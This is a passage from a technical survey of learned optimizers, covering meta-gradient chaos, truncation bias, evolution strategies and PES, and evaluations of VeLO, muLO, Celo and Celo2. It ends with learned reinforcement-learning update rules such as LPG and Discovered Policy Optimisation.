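The best single step has size 0.10. It removes the error in the steep direction $x$, but repeating it shrinks $y$ by only 1% per step. With 0.19, $x$ overshoots and bounces, shrinking by 10% per step, while $y$ shrinks almost twice as fast as before. An outer loop that measured the loss after one step would choose 0.10, although 0.19 gives a loss six times lower after 100 steps. Above 0.20 the bounces grow and the run diverges. The best fixed size for 100 steps is about 0.194, 3% below that limit. At 0.19 the final loss falls gently as the step size increases, but if the outer loop follows that slope slightly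 too far, the next gradient is in the trillions.

In neural networks, the edge between settings that train and settings that diverge is much less tidy. Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps, using 100 step sizes between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and keeping all randomness fixed. The runs were similar at first but ended at drastically different weights. This is chaos in the technical sense, meaning that small differences grow exponentially. The meta-loss develops near-discontinuities, so even an exact gradient describes only a tiny neighbourhood of the current setting. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps which settings make a network of 272 weights diverge. The boundary kept showing new detail as he zoomed in by more than ten orders of magnitude. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up on transformers, lists the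 fractal dimensions Sohl-Dickstein measured, which range from 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth curve would have a dimension of 1.

Random batches of data in the inner loop make training harder still, because they add noise to the outer gradient. The outer loop has to average many sampled gradients, and averaging $N$ of them reduces the error only by a factor of $\sqrt N$. *Gradients are Not All You Need* tests a learned optimizer that trains small digit classifiers. The variance of the outer gradient rose modestly with the length of the run at some values of the meta-parameters and exponentially at others. These results come from the most unstable of ten starting points and directions, and many of the directions tried gave smooth surfaces. Chaos is therefore a hazard in certain regions, though the quadratic example suggests that the good settings may lie close to them.

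One response is to change the inner training so that its gradients become usable. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) presents a way to compute exact outer gradients through training runs. With standard training routines these gradients were often infinite, so the paper modifies the routine to make the meta-loss smooth. That works for someone who controls the routine, but a general-purpose optimizer has to handle routines that other people choose.

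### What a short horizon leaves out

The usual remedy is truncation, which cuts the run into segments of $K$ steps and treats the state at the start of each segment as a constant. In the formula, this deletes every product of Jacobians that crosses a boundary. The outer loop then only has to store $K$ states instead of $T$, and it can update the meta-parameters after every segment. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their LSTM this way.

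Splitting training into short segments deletes the products in the gradient that capture each step's long-term effects. Metz and colleagues tested this by using the outer loop to learn Adam's step size for a small digit classifier trained for 10,000 inner steps, starting near the best value. With short segments, the step size fell and the meta-loss rose. The gradient summed over the segments was anti-correlated with the true gradient, so on average the outer loop moved the step size in the wrong direction. With segments of 1,000 steps or more, the outer loop raised the step size and the meta-loss fell.

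Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) explained why the error tends towards small steps in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They used a quadratic loss in 1,000 dimensions whose minimum shifts at random on every step, to imitate the noise from small batches. The noise makes the weights jitter, mostly in the steep directions, and cutting the step size immediately reduces both the jitter and the loss. An outer loop that optimizes only a few steps ahead therefore cuts the step size early, and the weights barely move in the shallow directions. A schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 kept the step size high for about 50 steps before reducing it, and ended with a loss of 4.25. The schedule that minimized the loss one step ahead ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from a well-chosen fixed setting.

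Wu and colleagues also showed that the greedy choice is optimal on a quadratic without noise if the optimizer can choose a new step size and momentum at every step. The short-sighted choice does worse in the noise-free example above because the step size has to stay fixed. In the setting they analysed, the bias requires both noise and uneven curvature, which most neural network training has.

One experiment fitted a decaying step-size schedule for a digit classifier, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule fitted with the 100-step horizon had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule fitted to the full run, although the gap in classification error was less drastic. The outer loop had ample time to minimise its meta-loss, so the problem was the meta-loss itself. In some early trials, a careless search did better because it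 got stuck at good settings before reaching the short-horizon optimum. Reusing one batch for every look-ahead step removed the noise, but the step sizes then became too large and training became unstable.

The bias is harmless when the inner loop is short, as in MAML, because the outer loop can evaluate the whole run. For an optimizer meant to train large networks, the outer loop somehow has to account for thousands of steps.

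### Gradients from random perturbations

Evolution strategies (ES) avoid differentiating through the run. The outer loop adds random noise $\epsilon_i$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to the meta-parameters, runs the optimizer and records the meta-loss. After $N$ such trials it computes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon_i\,\mathcal{L}(\varphi+\epsilon_i).$$

This works because $\mathcal{L}(\varphi+\epsilon)\approx\mathcal{L}(\varphi)+\epsilon^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}$. Multiplying by $\epsilon$ and averaging removes the first term and leaves $\sigma^2\nabla\mathcal{L}$. In practice, the outer loop evaluates the loss at both $\varphi+\epsilon$ and $\varphi-\epsilon$ and uses the difference, which greatly reduces the variance.

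For any $\sigma$, the estimate is correct on average for a smoothed meta-loss, the mean of $\mathcal{L}$ over a Gaussian centred on $\varphi$. Smoothing reduces the sharp variations that make exact gradients unusable, but it also moves the optimum. With $\sigma=0.01$ around the step size 0.19 in the example, about one trial in six would land beyond the cliff, so the smoothed meta-loss favours a smaller step size. This added caution may be desirable in a learned optimizer.

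The drawback of ES is that each trial returns a single number, so the number of trials needed grows with the number of meta-parameters. Exact gradients can still be worse, because their variance can become much larger. In one meta-training run by Metz and colleagues, the variance of the backpropagated gradient began about five orders of magnitude below that of ES and ended about twenty orders of magnitude above it. They therefore combined the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, which was more stable than using either alone. They also lengthened the segments from 50 steps to 10,000 as meta-training went on.

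ES on whole runs still allows only one update per run, and ES on short segments brings the truncation bias back. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to keep the short segments without the bias. Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES) maintains $N$ copies of the inner problem, called particles, each with its own state and an accumulator $\xi$ that starts at zero. For each segment, the algorithm does the following:

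1. It draws a new perturbation $\epsilon$ for each particle and runs that particle for $K$ steps with meta-parameters $\varphi+\epsilon$, continuing from the state the particle had reached.
2. It adds $\epsilon$ to the particle's accumulator, $\xi\leftarrow\xi+\epsilon$.
3. It multiplies the accumulator by the segment's loss, averages over particles and divides by $\sigma^2$.
4. It updates $\varphi$ with the result and goes on to the next segment, keeping the states and accumulators.

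Truncated ES would use only the newest $\epsilon$ in the third step. But the loss in segment 10 also depends on the perturbations in segments 1 to 9, because they affected the state in which segment 10 began. Multiplying by the sum of all the perturbations so far includes the earlier ones' effect in the gradient estimate.

The estimate is unbiased for the smoothed meta-loss, and also for the original meta-loss if the original is quadratic. Both results assume that $\varphi$ stays fixed throughout the run. In practice, $\varphi$ changes after every segment, so each particle's state partly reflects older meta-parameters, and the outer loop has to take small steps to limit the mismatch.

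Removing the bias can increase the variance. The accumulator is a sum of independent draws, so it grows noisier with every segment, even if the current loss hardly depends on the early ones. Vicol and colleagues calculated that the variance rises at least in proportion to the number of segments when the gradients from different steps are unrelated, but can fall when they are identical. In a test with a tiny language model on 10,000 characters, the variance fell at first and then rose linearly as they split the sequence into more segments. Adding the backpropagated gradient of the latest segment reduced the variance by one to two orders of magnitude.

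The trade was still worthwhile in their experiments. When they meta-trained a learned optimizer on runs of 1,000 steps with segments of 4 steps, PES reached a lower meta-loss than truncated ES and varied less between starting points. On the digit classifier and schedule that Wu and colleagues had used, truncated ES settled on poor values, while PES found the right region. Vicol later proposed a simpler variant in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023). This variant draws one perturbation per particle and keeps it for the whole run, so the variance no longer depends on the number of segments. It outperformed PES on every task in the paper's comparison, but PES remains in use, for example in *Celo2*.

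### Spending the compute on late steps

An unbiased gradient doesn't help with steps that meta-training rarely reaches. Runs typically start from random weights and last between 100 and 2,000 steps, with short runs more common than long ones. Every run therefore repeats the first hundred steps, even long after the optimizer has learned to handle them. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addresses this waste with a method called ELO.

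ELO's first component is a resume buffer. After each run, the algorithm finds the step with the lowest loss, after which progress stalled or reversed, and saves that step's complete state, including what PES needs to continue. The next run starts from this state with probability 0.8, and otherwise from random weights. Each run lasts at most 2,000 steps, but consecutive runs can join into a much longer one. Training reached step 91,221 when the probability was 0.9, compared with 5,153 when it was 0.1.

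On its own, the buffer made meta-training unstable, because an untrained optimizer makes errors that compound over a long run. The second component is therefore supervision by a hand-designed expert. At every inner step, the expert and the learned optimizer each propose an update from the same state, $e_n$ and $g_n$. The weights move by the mixture $(1-\rho)e_n+\rho g_n$, and the meta-loss at that step is

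$$(1-\rho)\Big[0.7\,\big(1-\cos(e_n,g_n)\big)+0.3\,\big|\,\|e_n\|-\|g_n\|\,\big|\Big]+\rho\,f(\theta_n).$$

The bracket penalises differences in direction and in length separately, which worked better than a plain squared error. Over meta-training, $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1, so the optimizer begins by imitating the expert and ends by minimising the task loss alone. It can therefore surpass the expert. Chen and colleagues had also used imitation, but they alternated it with task training instead of blending the two.

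Huang and colleagues applied ELO to a small per-weight network and to Celo2. Adam was the better expert for the per-weight network, and Muon was the better expert for Celo2. Muon is a recent hand-designed rule that, like Celo2, approximately orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix. Meta-training used four tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels and a classifier with one hidden layer of 32 units. It took 4 hours 23 minutes for the per-weight network and 6 hours 25 minutes for Celo2 on a single H100 graphics processor, which is 36% and 24% longer than without ELO. Each time covers one run and excludes the search for good settings.

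The table gives the percentage accuracy on ImageNet of a convolutional network and a vision transformer after 50,000 steps. AdamW is Adam with a separate term that shrinks the weights.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Per-weight network | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| Per-weight network with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

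ELO made the per-weight network work on the transformer, where it had nearly failed, but the network still trailed AdamW on ResNet-50. Celo2 already matched or beat AdamW without ELO, and adding ELO improved it by about half a point or less. The image comparison did not include Muon.

On language models, Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW at all three sizes. It also reached a lower validation loss than Muon, the best hand-designed rule, on GPT-2 models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. The largest model is the cleaner test because Huang and colleagues had used the smaller two to choose settings, comparing experts on the 30-million-parameter model and picking the resume probability on the 124-million-parameter one. They acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones, and suspect that meta-training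 on larger tasks would help.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning about long runs. With the per-weight network, expert supervision alone brought a large improvement, and the buffer added a further gain that grew late in training. In the final tests, every optimizer, learned or not, ran with a tuned step size and a cosine schedule that lowered it over the run. People still chose this schedule by hand, and how the step size changes over a run is the part of an optimizer's behaviour that short horizons distort.

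## Whether learned optimizers work on new and larger tasks

Meta-training on full-size networks would take far too much compute, so a learned optimizer has to be meta-trained on small tasks and still work on large ones. Meta-generalization, as defined earlier, covers changes to different data, a different architecture, a wider network (more units per layer), a deeper network (more layers), or a longer training run. An optimizer may work under one of these changes and fail under another. The 2016 LSTM did well on image classes absent from its meta-training, but failed when only the activation function changed. Longer training counts as a change even when the network stays the same, because the optimizer reaches stages of the run that its unrolls never included.

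### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem seems to make a universal optimizer impossible. It covers algorithms that search for a low value of a function by evaluating one new point at a time, where both the points and the possible values are finite in number. All such algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible function.

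If every function is equally likely, the values found so far carry no information about the remaining ones. For example, there are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points. If the value at the first point turns out to be 1, four functions remain. Two of them have a 0 at the second point and two have a 0 at the third, so neither point is a better place to look next.

The theorem implies that any advantage a learned optimizer has comes from regularities in its tasks, and that it must do worse on functions without them. But nearly all the functions in that average are random tables of values with no slope to follow, and the losses of neural networks are a tiny, highly structured minority. The theorem is therefore consistent with one optimizer beating Adam on every network anyone will ever train. It also doesn't show how well a rule meta-trained on small networks will work on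 larger ones, which depends on the regularities they share.

### VeLO and the attempt to cover everything

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to solve the problem by scaling up meta-training. Their "versatile learned optimizer" took about 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips), roughly ten times the compute used to train the language model GPT-3, according to *Celo2*. The meta-training tasks combined many data sets, loss functions and layer sizes with models ranging from small image classifiers to transformers and other learned optimizers.

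VeLO has two levels of networks. At the upper level, each weight matrix or bias vector has its own copy of an LSTM with 512 hidden units, whose inputs include averages of the gradients, the training loss and the fraction of training completed. The LSTM is a hypernetwork, meaning that it generates the weights of another network. This second network has two hidden layers of four units and computes the step for every weight in that matrix or vector. VeLO can therefore use a different rule for each layer and each stage of training, while the computation per weight stays that of a tiny network. Sending the small network extra inputs from the upper level, as Wichrowska and colleagues did, would have made it slower. The LSTMs also share a common signal, so one layer's update can depend on the state of the others.

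The meta-loss was the training loss at the last step. The outer loop estimated the gradient of this loss with evolution strategies on complete runs rather than truncated ones. Because only the end of the run counted, VeLO's loss may level off or even rise for a while in the middle. To keep tasks with large losses from dominating, the team scaled each task's gradient to length one before averaging.

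Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one accelerator in under an hour. They compared it with Adam at the best of 15 learning rates, and measured how many steps Adam needed to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000. Adam needed more steps on every task, and over four times as many on about half of them. VeLO also usually beat NAdamW, an Adam variant, tuned by searching over 1,000 settings per task. This was a much stronger baseline because the search also covered momentum, weight decay and a cosine schedule. But the 83 tasks resembled the meta-training tasks, so the results are better evidence that VeLO can handle new combinations of familiar parts than that it can handle large models.

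The first independent evaluation was much less favourable. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on an optimizer benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which the VeLO team had also used. VeLO's user has to enter the planned number of training steps, because the LSTM takes the fraction completed as an input. Rezk and colleagues found that this number is a hyperparameter that needs tuning for each problem, although VeLO was supposed to need no tuning. They also compared VeLO's losses on four workloads with those of baselines at default settings, and concluded that VeLO did not necessarily find better solutions and did not reduce the training loss faster.

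VeLO did better in a later test. In *PyLO*, a 2026 paper on a software library of the same name, Janson, Thérien and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. VeLO reached about 78.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for tuned Adam with a cosine schedule. On a language model with 355 million weights, VeLO's final loss was 2.89 and Adam's was 2.91. These gains are modest and fall far short of the fourfold speed-ups on small tasks, but they show that VeLO can work well on realistic models.

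*Celo2*, however, reports that VeLO works only up to about 600 million parameters. VeLO also stagnated at low scores when training agents to play Atari video games, and the original VeLO paper had reported similar failures in reinforcement learning. Training VeLO on thousands of tasks with an enormous compute budget widened the range of networks it could train, but the size of that budget left little prospect of widening the range further in the same way.

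### Rescaling the update with width

Some failures on wide networks have a simple cause that a formula can correct. Suppose a hidden unit has $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and its activation before the nonlinearity is $\sum_j w_jx_j$. A training step changes this sum by $\sum_j \Delta w_jx_j$. The gradient for $w_j$ is proportional to $x_j$, so the updates tend to line up with the inputs, and the terms add instead of cancelling. If every input has size 1 and every weight moves by 0.001, the sum changes by about 0.13 with 128 inputs and by about 8 with 8,192. An optimizer that learned a suitable step size on narrow networks will therefore change the sums in a wide network too much and ruin its training, even if it moves each weight by the usual amount.

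Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *μLO*, solved this with the maximal update parametrization, or μP, a set of scaling rules that already let people reuse Adam's step size at other widths. For weights in hidden layers the learned update becomes

$$w_t=w_{t-1}-\frac{1}{n}\,\alpha\,\lambda_1\,d\,e^{\lambda_2 m},$$

where $d$ and $m$ are the direction and magnitude that the optimizer outputs for that weight, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are small constants. In VeLO's architecture $\alpha$ is a step size for the whole matrix, and in the simpler per-weight optimizer it is 1. The factor $1/n$ cancels the growth of the sum.

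The starting weights are scaled differently because they are random, so their contributions mostly cancel. A sum of $n$ independent terms grows only as $\sqrt n$, so hidden weights start with variance $1/n$. Output weights start with variance 1, and the layer's outputs are divided by $n$. These rules also apply during meta-training, so the optimizer learns steps that suit the rescaling.

Thérien and colleagues meta-trained optimizers on one kind of image classifier, with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024 and runs of 1,000 steps. Meta-training the simpler version took 100 GPU-hours. They then used the optimizers to train wider classifiers, vision transformers and language models for 5,000 steps. Without the rescaling, the per-weight optimizer diverged at widths above 2,048, even on the kind of classifier used in meta-training. With the rescaling, the loss kept falling smoothly as width increased.

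The team ranked six optimizers by training loss on the widest version of each of five tasks. After 5,000 steps, the average ranks were 1.6 for the rescaled per-weight optimizer, 2.0 for the rescaled VeLO architecture, 2.6 for Adam with μP and 3.8 for AdamW. The same two learned designs without rescaling came last, at 5.2 and 5.8. Ranks don't show the size of the gaps, which were substantial on some image classifiers but small or absent on the transformers.

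Thérien and colleagues tuned the hand-designed baselines over more than 500 settings per task, but only at width 1,024. AdamW without μP needs a new step size when the width changes, so its poor rank at the largest widths partly reflects settings tuned for a different width. They acknowledge that they did not have the resources to retune it at every width. Adam with μP is the fairer comparison, and the learned optimizers' lead over it was smaller.

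The rescaling also helped on networks with 16 layers instead of 3 and on runs of 25,000 steps, although μP's theory covers neither. The researchers suspect this is because activations stay stable. But the rescaling left most of the problem with long runs unsolved. In Janson and colleagues' ImageNet test, the rescaled optimizer diverged after 65,000 of the 150,000 steps, with a peak accuracy of 62%. Adding a hand-made cosine schedule let it complete the run and reach 71%, still well below Adam.

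### Separating the rule from the step size

An update rule has to choose a direction and a distance. *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer called Celo that uses a separate network to choose each. A small network computes an update for each weight, and an LSTM multiplies all the updates by one number $\eta_t=\alpha e^{o_t}$, where $o_t$ is the LSTM's output and $\alpha$ is a constant. The LSTM receives only the progress of the run and normalised features of the loss. It receives no statistics about individual layers, because these differ greatly between small and large networks.

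The researchers meta-trained the optimizer in two stages, first training the update rule, then freezing it and training the scheduler. They scored each run by dividing tuned Adam's final loss by the optimizer's, so a score above 1 means the optimizer beat Adam. To limit the effect of outliers, they averaged only the middle half of the scores. The average was 1.20 with two-stage training but 0.89 when both parts were trained together, apparently because the optimizer then quickly overfitted its few training tasks.

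There were only four of these tasks, and all involved classifying 8-by-8-pixel images. To make them more varied, Celo uses task augmentation, as VeLO did. It draws a random number $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000, divides the starting weights by $\tau$, and multiplies the weights by $\tau$ whenever the network uses them. The network computes the same function at first, but a step of size $\delta$ in a stored weight now changes the effective weight by $\tau\delta$. The same step can be far too small in one run and far too large in the next, so a rule that relies on the usual scale of the weights does badly. Without task augmentation, Celo's score fell to 1.07.

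Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo on four tasks in 24 GPU-hours and evaluated it on 17 unseen tasks, including convolutional networks, small transformers, recurrent language models and the training of another learned optimizer. It outperformed 15 hand-designed optimizers, most of them tuned over 15 step sizes and NAdamW over 1,000 settings. Celo's learned rule and its scheduler both contributed. The rule without the scheduler scored 0.99, and Adam's rule with a learned scheduler scored 1.06. The "VeLO" in the main comparison was a smaller version retrained on the same four tasks, so Celo's lead over it is stronger evidence about architecture and training than about the original VeLO. Every evaluation run lasted 2,000 steps, the maximum in meta-training, so the experiment tested new data and architectures but not longer training.

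On much larger tasks, Celo failed. *Celo2*, from the same group, blames the learned scheduler and returns the choice of step size to the user. The small network now outputs only a direction $d$ for each weight. For a weight matrix $P$ with the directions collected in a matrix $D$, the update is

$$P\leftarrow P-\eta_t\frac{O(D)}{\|O(D)\|_{\text{rms}}}-\eta_t\lambda P.$$

Here $O$ is an orthogonalization step, explained below, and the last term is ordinary weight decay. Dividing by the root-mean-square size of the update gives every matrix an update of the same typical size, which $\eta_t$ then scales. The learned network can therefore no longer make the step too long, because it controls only the relative sizes and signs of the changes within a matrix.

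The paper tested these choices on a language model with 30 million parameters, in a version without orthogonalization. The validation loss was 3.81 with normalization and 3.96 without it. Normalizing only at test time gave 3.99, so the benefit depends on normalizing during meta-training too. Letting the network output a magnitude as well as a direction raised the loss to 3.90. Leaving out task augmentation had the largest effect, raising the loss to 4.42.

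Meta-training Celo2 on Celo's four image tasks took 4.5 GPU-hours. In the largest test, Celo2 stably trained a GPT-3-style language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in meta-training. The paper describes Celo2 as outperforming AdamW and VeLO on this model in one passage, but as only competitive with them in another. On ImageNet, a vision transformer trained with Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps, and Celo2 also beat AdamW. That run lasted 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest unroll in meta-training. On three Atari games, Celo2 did about as well as tuned AdamW.

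The tuning budgets look reasonable. For language models, Celo2 was tried with seven step sizes and three weight-decay settings. AdamW started from values that earlier researchers had found with larger searches, including 13 step sizes for the smallest model. VeLO ran without tuning, as designed. Unlike VeLO, Celo2 has to be tuned much like AdamW, because its best step size fell from 0.000464 on the 30-million-parameter model to 0.00002 on the largest, a factor of 23.

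### How much of Celo2 is learned

Much of Celo2 was designed by hand. In the large-scale tests, the step size followed a hand-designed schedule with a short warm-up and a cosine decay. AdamW updated the embeddings (the vectors that represent words) and other parameters that aren't matrices inside the network. The orthogonalization came from Muon.

Any matrix stretches space by different amounts along different directions, and its singular values are these amounts. In a typical update a few singular values are large and the rest are small, so most of the change happens along a few directions. Orthogonalization makes them all roughly equal. Celo2 and Muon do this with five rounds of a formula, the Newton–Schulz iteration, that replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with

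$$3.4445\,\sigma-4.7750\,\sigma^3+2.0315\,\sigma^5.$$

A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then stays between roughly 0.7 and 1.2. Rare directions in the gradient end up with nearly the same influence as common ones.

A version called Celo2-base omits orthogonalization and AdamW, and uses the learned rule for every parameter. It remained stable when training a language model with 124 million parameters, so the learned rule can work without these additions. Each addition still improved the result, and the improvement was larger when meta-training had also included them.

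One variant of Celo2 scales its updates by 0.2, as the chosen version of Muon does, so comparing the two almost isolates the effect of the learned part. They differ only in that Muon orthogonalises momentum, while Celo2 orthogonalises the output of its trained network. On the 124-million-parameter model, the variant's final validation loss was 3.35588 and Muon's was 3.35636. The variant was ahead for most of the run, but a final gap of 0.0005 is too small to count as a win. The default Celo2, which doesn't scale its updates by 0.2, finished behind both at 3.36785.

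Muon's tuning is also hard to check. *Celo2* describes a search over ten step sizes but lists only seven, and the reported best value, 0.01, is not among them. In Huang and colleagues' test at 1.3 billion parameters, Muon came out ahead. It seems fair to call Celo2 a learned component inside a hand-designed optimizer. The component matches momentum after training only on tiny images, which is impressive evidence of meta-generalization, but people who already use Muon do not yet have much reason to switch.

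### Time and memory

Step counts are also a poor measure of compute, because a learned optimizer does more work in each step. Janson and colleagues measured the difference on a 355-million-parameter language model, using one A100 graphics processor and batches of four sequences. The standard code computes about 30 to 39 input features for every weight and stores them in main memory. Their faster code keeps the features in the processor's registers and recomputes them when needed. The last column includes the time for the forward and backward passes, which is about 590 milliseconds in every case.

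| Optimizer | Optimizer step (ms) | Whole training step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 20 | 610 |
| VeLO, standard code | 2,379 | 2,969 |
| VeLO, fast code | 284 | 874 |
| Per-weight network, standard code | 2,872 | 3,462 |
| Per-weight network, fast code | 319 | 909 |

Even with the fast code, VeLO would have to reach the same loss in about 30% fewer steps to match Adam's total training time. Larger batches shrink the relative overhead because the forward and backward passes take longer while the optimizer's work stays the same. Several processors can also share the optimizer's work. On four H100 processors and a smaller language model, this reduced the extra time per training step to 13% for VeLO and 9% for the per-weight network. Muon's extra time was about 2%.

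Memory can limit which models an optimizer can train. The earlier implementations of both learned optimizers, written in Google's JAX framework, ran out of memory on a one-billion-parameter model with 80 gigabytes available, while the new code could train it. Throughout training, the weights and Adam's two running averages together take three times the memory of the weights alone. Celo2 needs about five times, because it stores three momentum averages with different time scales and an average of squared gradients. *Celo2* reports that orthogonalization makes the optimizer about 1.3 times slower than Adam, and that Celo2-base, which omits it, takes the same time as Adam.

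### Searching for a program instead

A rule written as a short program avoids most of these drawbacks. Lion, the sign-based rule from a 2023 program search, stores one running average per weight, compared with Adam's two, and has no network to evaluate. Engineers can add it to existing training code in a few lines. The search is harder to guide because a program made of discrete operations has no gradient with respect to its text, so evolutionary search tries random variants. A language model can write the candidates instead, and can start from known rules such as Adam and Muon.

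Either way, testing thousands of candidates is practical only on small tasks, and the winners then have to work in full-scale training, just as VeLO and its successors had to. A short formula has fewer ways to overfit the small tasks than a network with thousands of meta-parameters, but its step size or decay constant can still be wrong for a larger model. The experiments with μLO, Celo and Celo2 did not include Lion as a baseline, so they don't show whether a trained network is worth the extra compute compared with a program found by search.

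## Learned rules for updating a reinforcement learning agent

A learned optimizer updates parameters using the gradient of a given loss. In reinforcement learning, the loss itself can also be designed. The agent should collect as much future reward as possible, but a reward may arrive hundreds of steps after the action that earned it. Practical algorithms therefore train the agent towards substitute targets computed from recent experience. Researchers have mostly designed these targets by hand, but an outer loop can learn them instead.

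The standard hand-designed scheme is the actor-critic. The agent's network outputs a policy $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of each action in state $s$, and a value $V(s)$, its estimate of future reward from that state. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the target for $V(s)$ is $r+\gamma V(s')$. With a reward of 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $V(s')=5$, the target is 5.5. Using one prediction in the target for another is called bootstrapping. The gap between the target and $V(s)$ estimates the advantage, or how much better the action turned out than expected. The policy update raises the action's probability if the gap is positive and lowers it if the gap is negative. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a common algorithm of this kind.

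The learned rules described here replace the formulas for the targets but keep gradient descent. A network with meta-parameters $\varphi$ takes the agent's experience as input and outputs targets, and SGD or Adam updates the agent's weights to fit them. After meta-training, $\varphi$ stays fixed, but the agent's weights keep changing during a task, unlike those of a memory-based learner such as RL².

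### Learned Policy Gradient

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, removed the value function altogether. Their agent outputs a policy and a vector $y(s)$ of 30 numbers, and nobody specified what these numbers should predict. The update rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is an LSTM that reads 20 steps of experience from last to first, so at each step its hidden state already holds information about what happened afterwards. Its inputs are the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and the prediction vectors for the current and next states. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights move in the direction

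$$\Delta\theta\propto\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\big].$$

A positive $\hat\pi$ makes the chosen action more likely, and a negative one less likely. The second term pulls $y$ towards $\hat y$, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. The LSTM never receives the observation or the list of available actions, so the same rule can train agents for games with different screens and controls.

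The outer loop ran 960 agents in parallel, each in its own environment. After every five updates, it estimated how much reward the updated agents would collect and differentiated back through those updates. Truncating the calculation this way risks the short-horizon bias described earlier. The prediction $y$ also has no effect on behaviour at first, so the LSTM has to learn both what to predict and how to use the prediction, and neither helps without the other. Meta-training was unstable without several aids, including penalties on large targets and a separate search for good step sizes in each environment.

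Most of the 15 toy training environments were small grid worlds with objects to collect or avoid, and the rest were chains in which the first action determines a reward up to 50 steps later. In most of them, the agent was a lookup table rather than a neural network. LPG beat A2C on most of these environments, even though the outer loop used A2C to improve LPG. A variant that received an ordinary value function and learned only the policy target did much worse than LPG, which suggests that the learned predictions helped.

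In an experiment to find out what the components of $y$ represent, LPG updated only $y$ while the policy stayed fixed in a new grid world. Some components grew large near rewarding objects, and the large values then spread to neighbouring cells, much as value estimates do. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as well as from a standard value estimate. It could also recover values for shorter horizons from $y$, which it could not do from the standard estimate. This second comparison slightly favours $y$, because $y$ has 30 numbers per state and the standard estimate has one, but the meta-loss did not require $y$ to encode values. Different random starting vectors also converged to nearly the same predictions, although no theorem guarantees this for LPG.

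The team then used LPG to train image-based agents on 57 Atari games. The agents outscored humans on 14. LPG beat A2C on a few games but did worse overall. Atari performance improved as meta-training included more toy environments, and the delayed-reward chains helped particularly. Oh and colleagues selected the rule and its settings by performance on two of the Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, so the games weren't completely unseen. Still, a rule that had mostly trained lookup tables could train convolutional networks on images, a much larger jump than most learned optimizers had managed by then.

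### A learned rule that became a formula

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched a far narrower space built around proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience. Let $\rho$ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ its advantage. Maximising $\rho A$ alone would change the policy too much based on noisy estimates, so PPO removes the incentive for further change once $\rho$ has moved $\epsilon$ away from 1 in the direction that increases $\rho A$.

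PPO is one case of mirror learning, a theoretical framework in which the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho A-f(\rho,A)\big].$$

The drift function $f$ penalises changes to the policy. If $f$ is never negative, and both $f$ and its slope are zero at $\rho=1$, then an update never makes the policy worse, and the policy's return converges to the optimum. This theorem assumes exact maximisation, which gradient steps on sampled data only approximate.

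Lu and colleagues used a small network for $f$ and designed it to satisfy the conditions whatever its weights. They initialized it close to PPO's drift function, then improved it with evolution strategies over 672 generations of 32 candidates. They scored each candidate by the final return of agents trained with it for 30 million steps. The only training environment was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and the search took two days on four graphics processors. They called the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO).

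Because $f$ depends on only two quantities, the researchers could plot it and look for a pattern. They condensed what they saw into a formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

$$f(\rho,A)=\begin{cases}\max\big(0,\;(\rho-1)A-2\tanh\frac{(\rho-1)A}{2}\big) & A\ge 0\\[4pt]\max\big(0,\;A\log\rho-0.6\tanh\frac{A\log\rho}{0.6}\big) & A<0.\end{cases}$$

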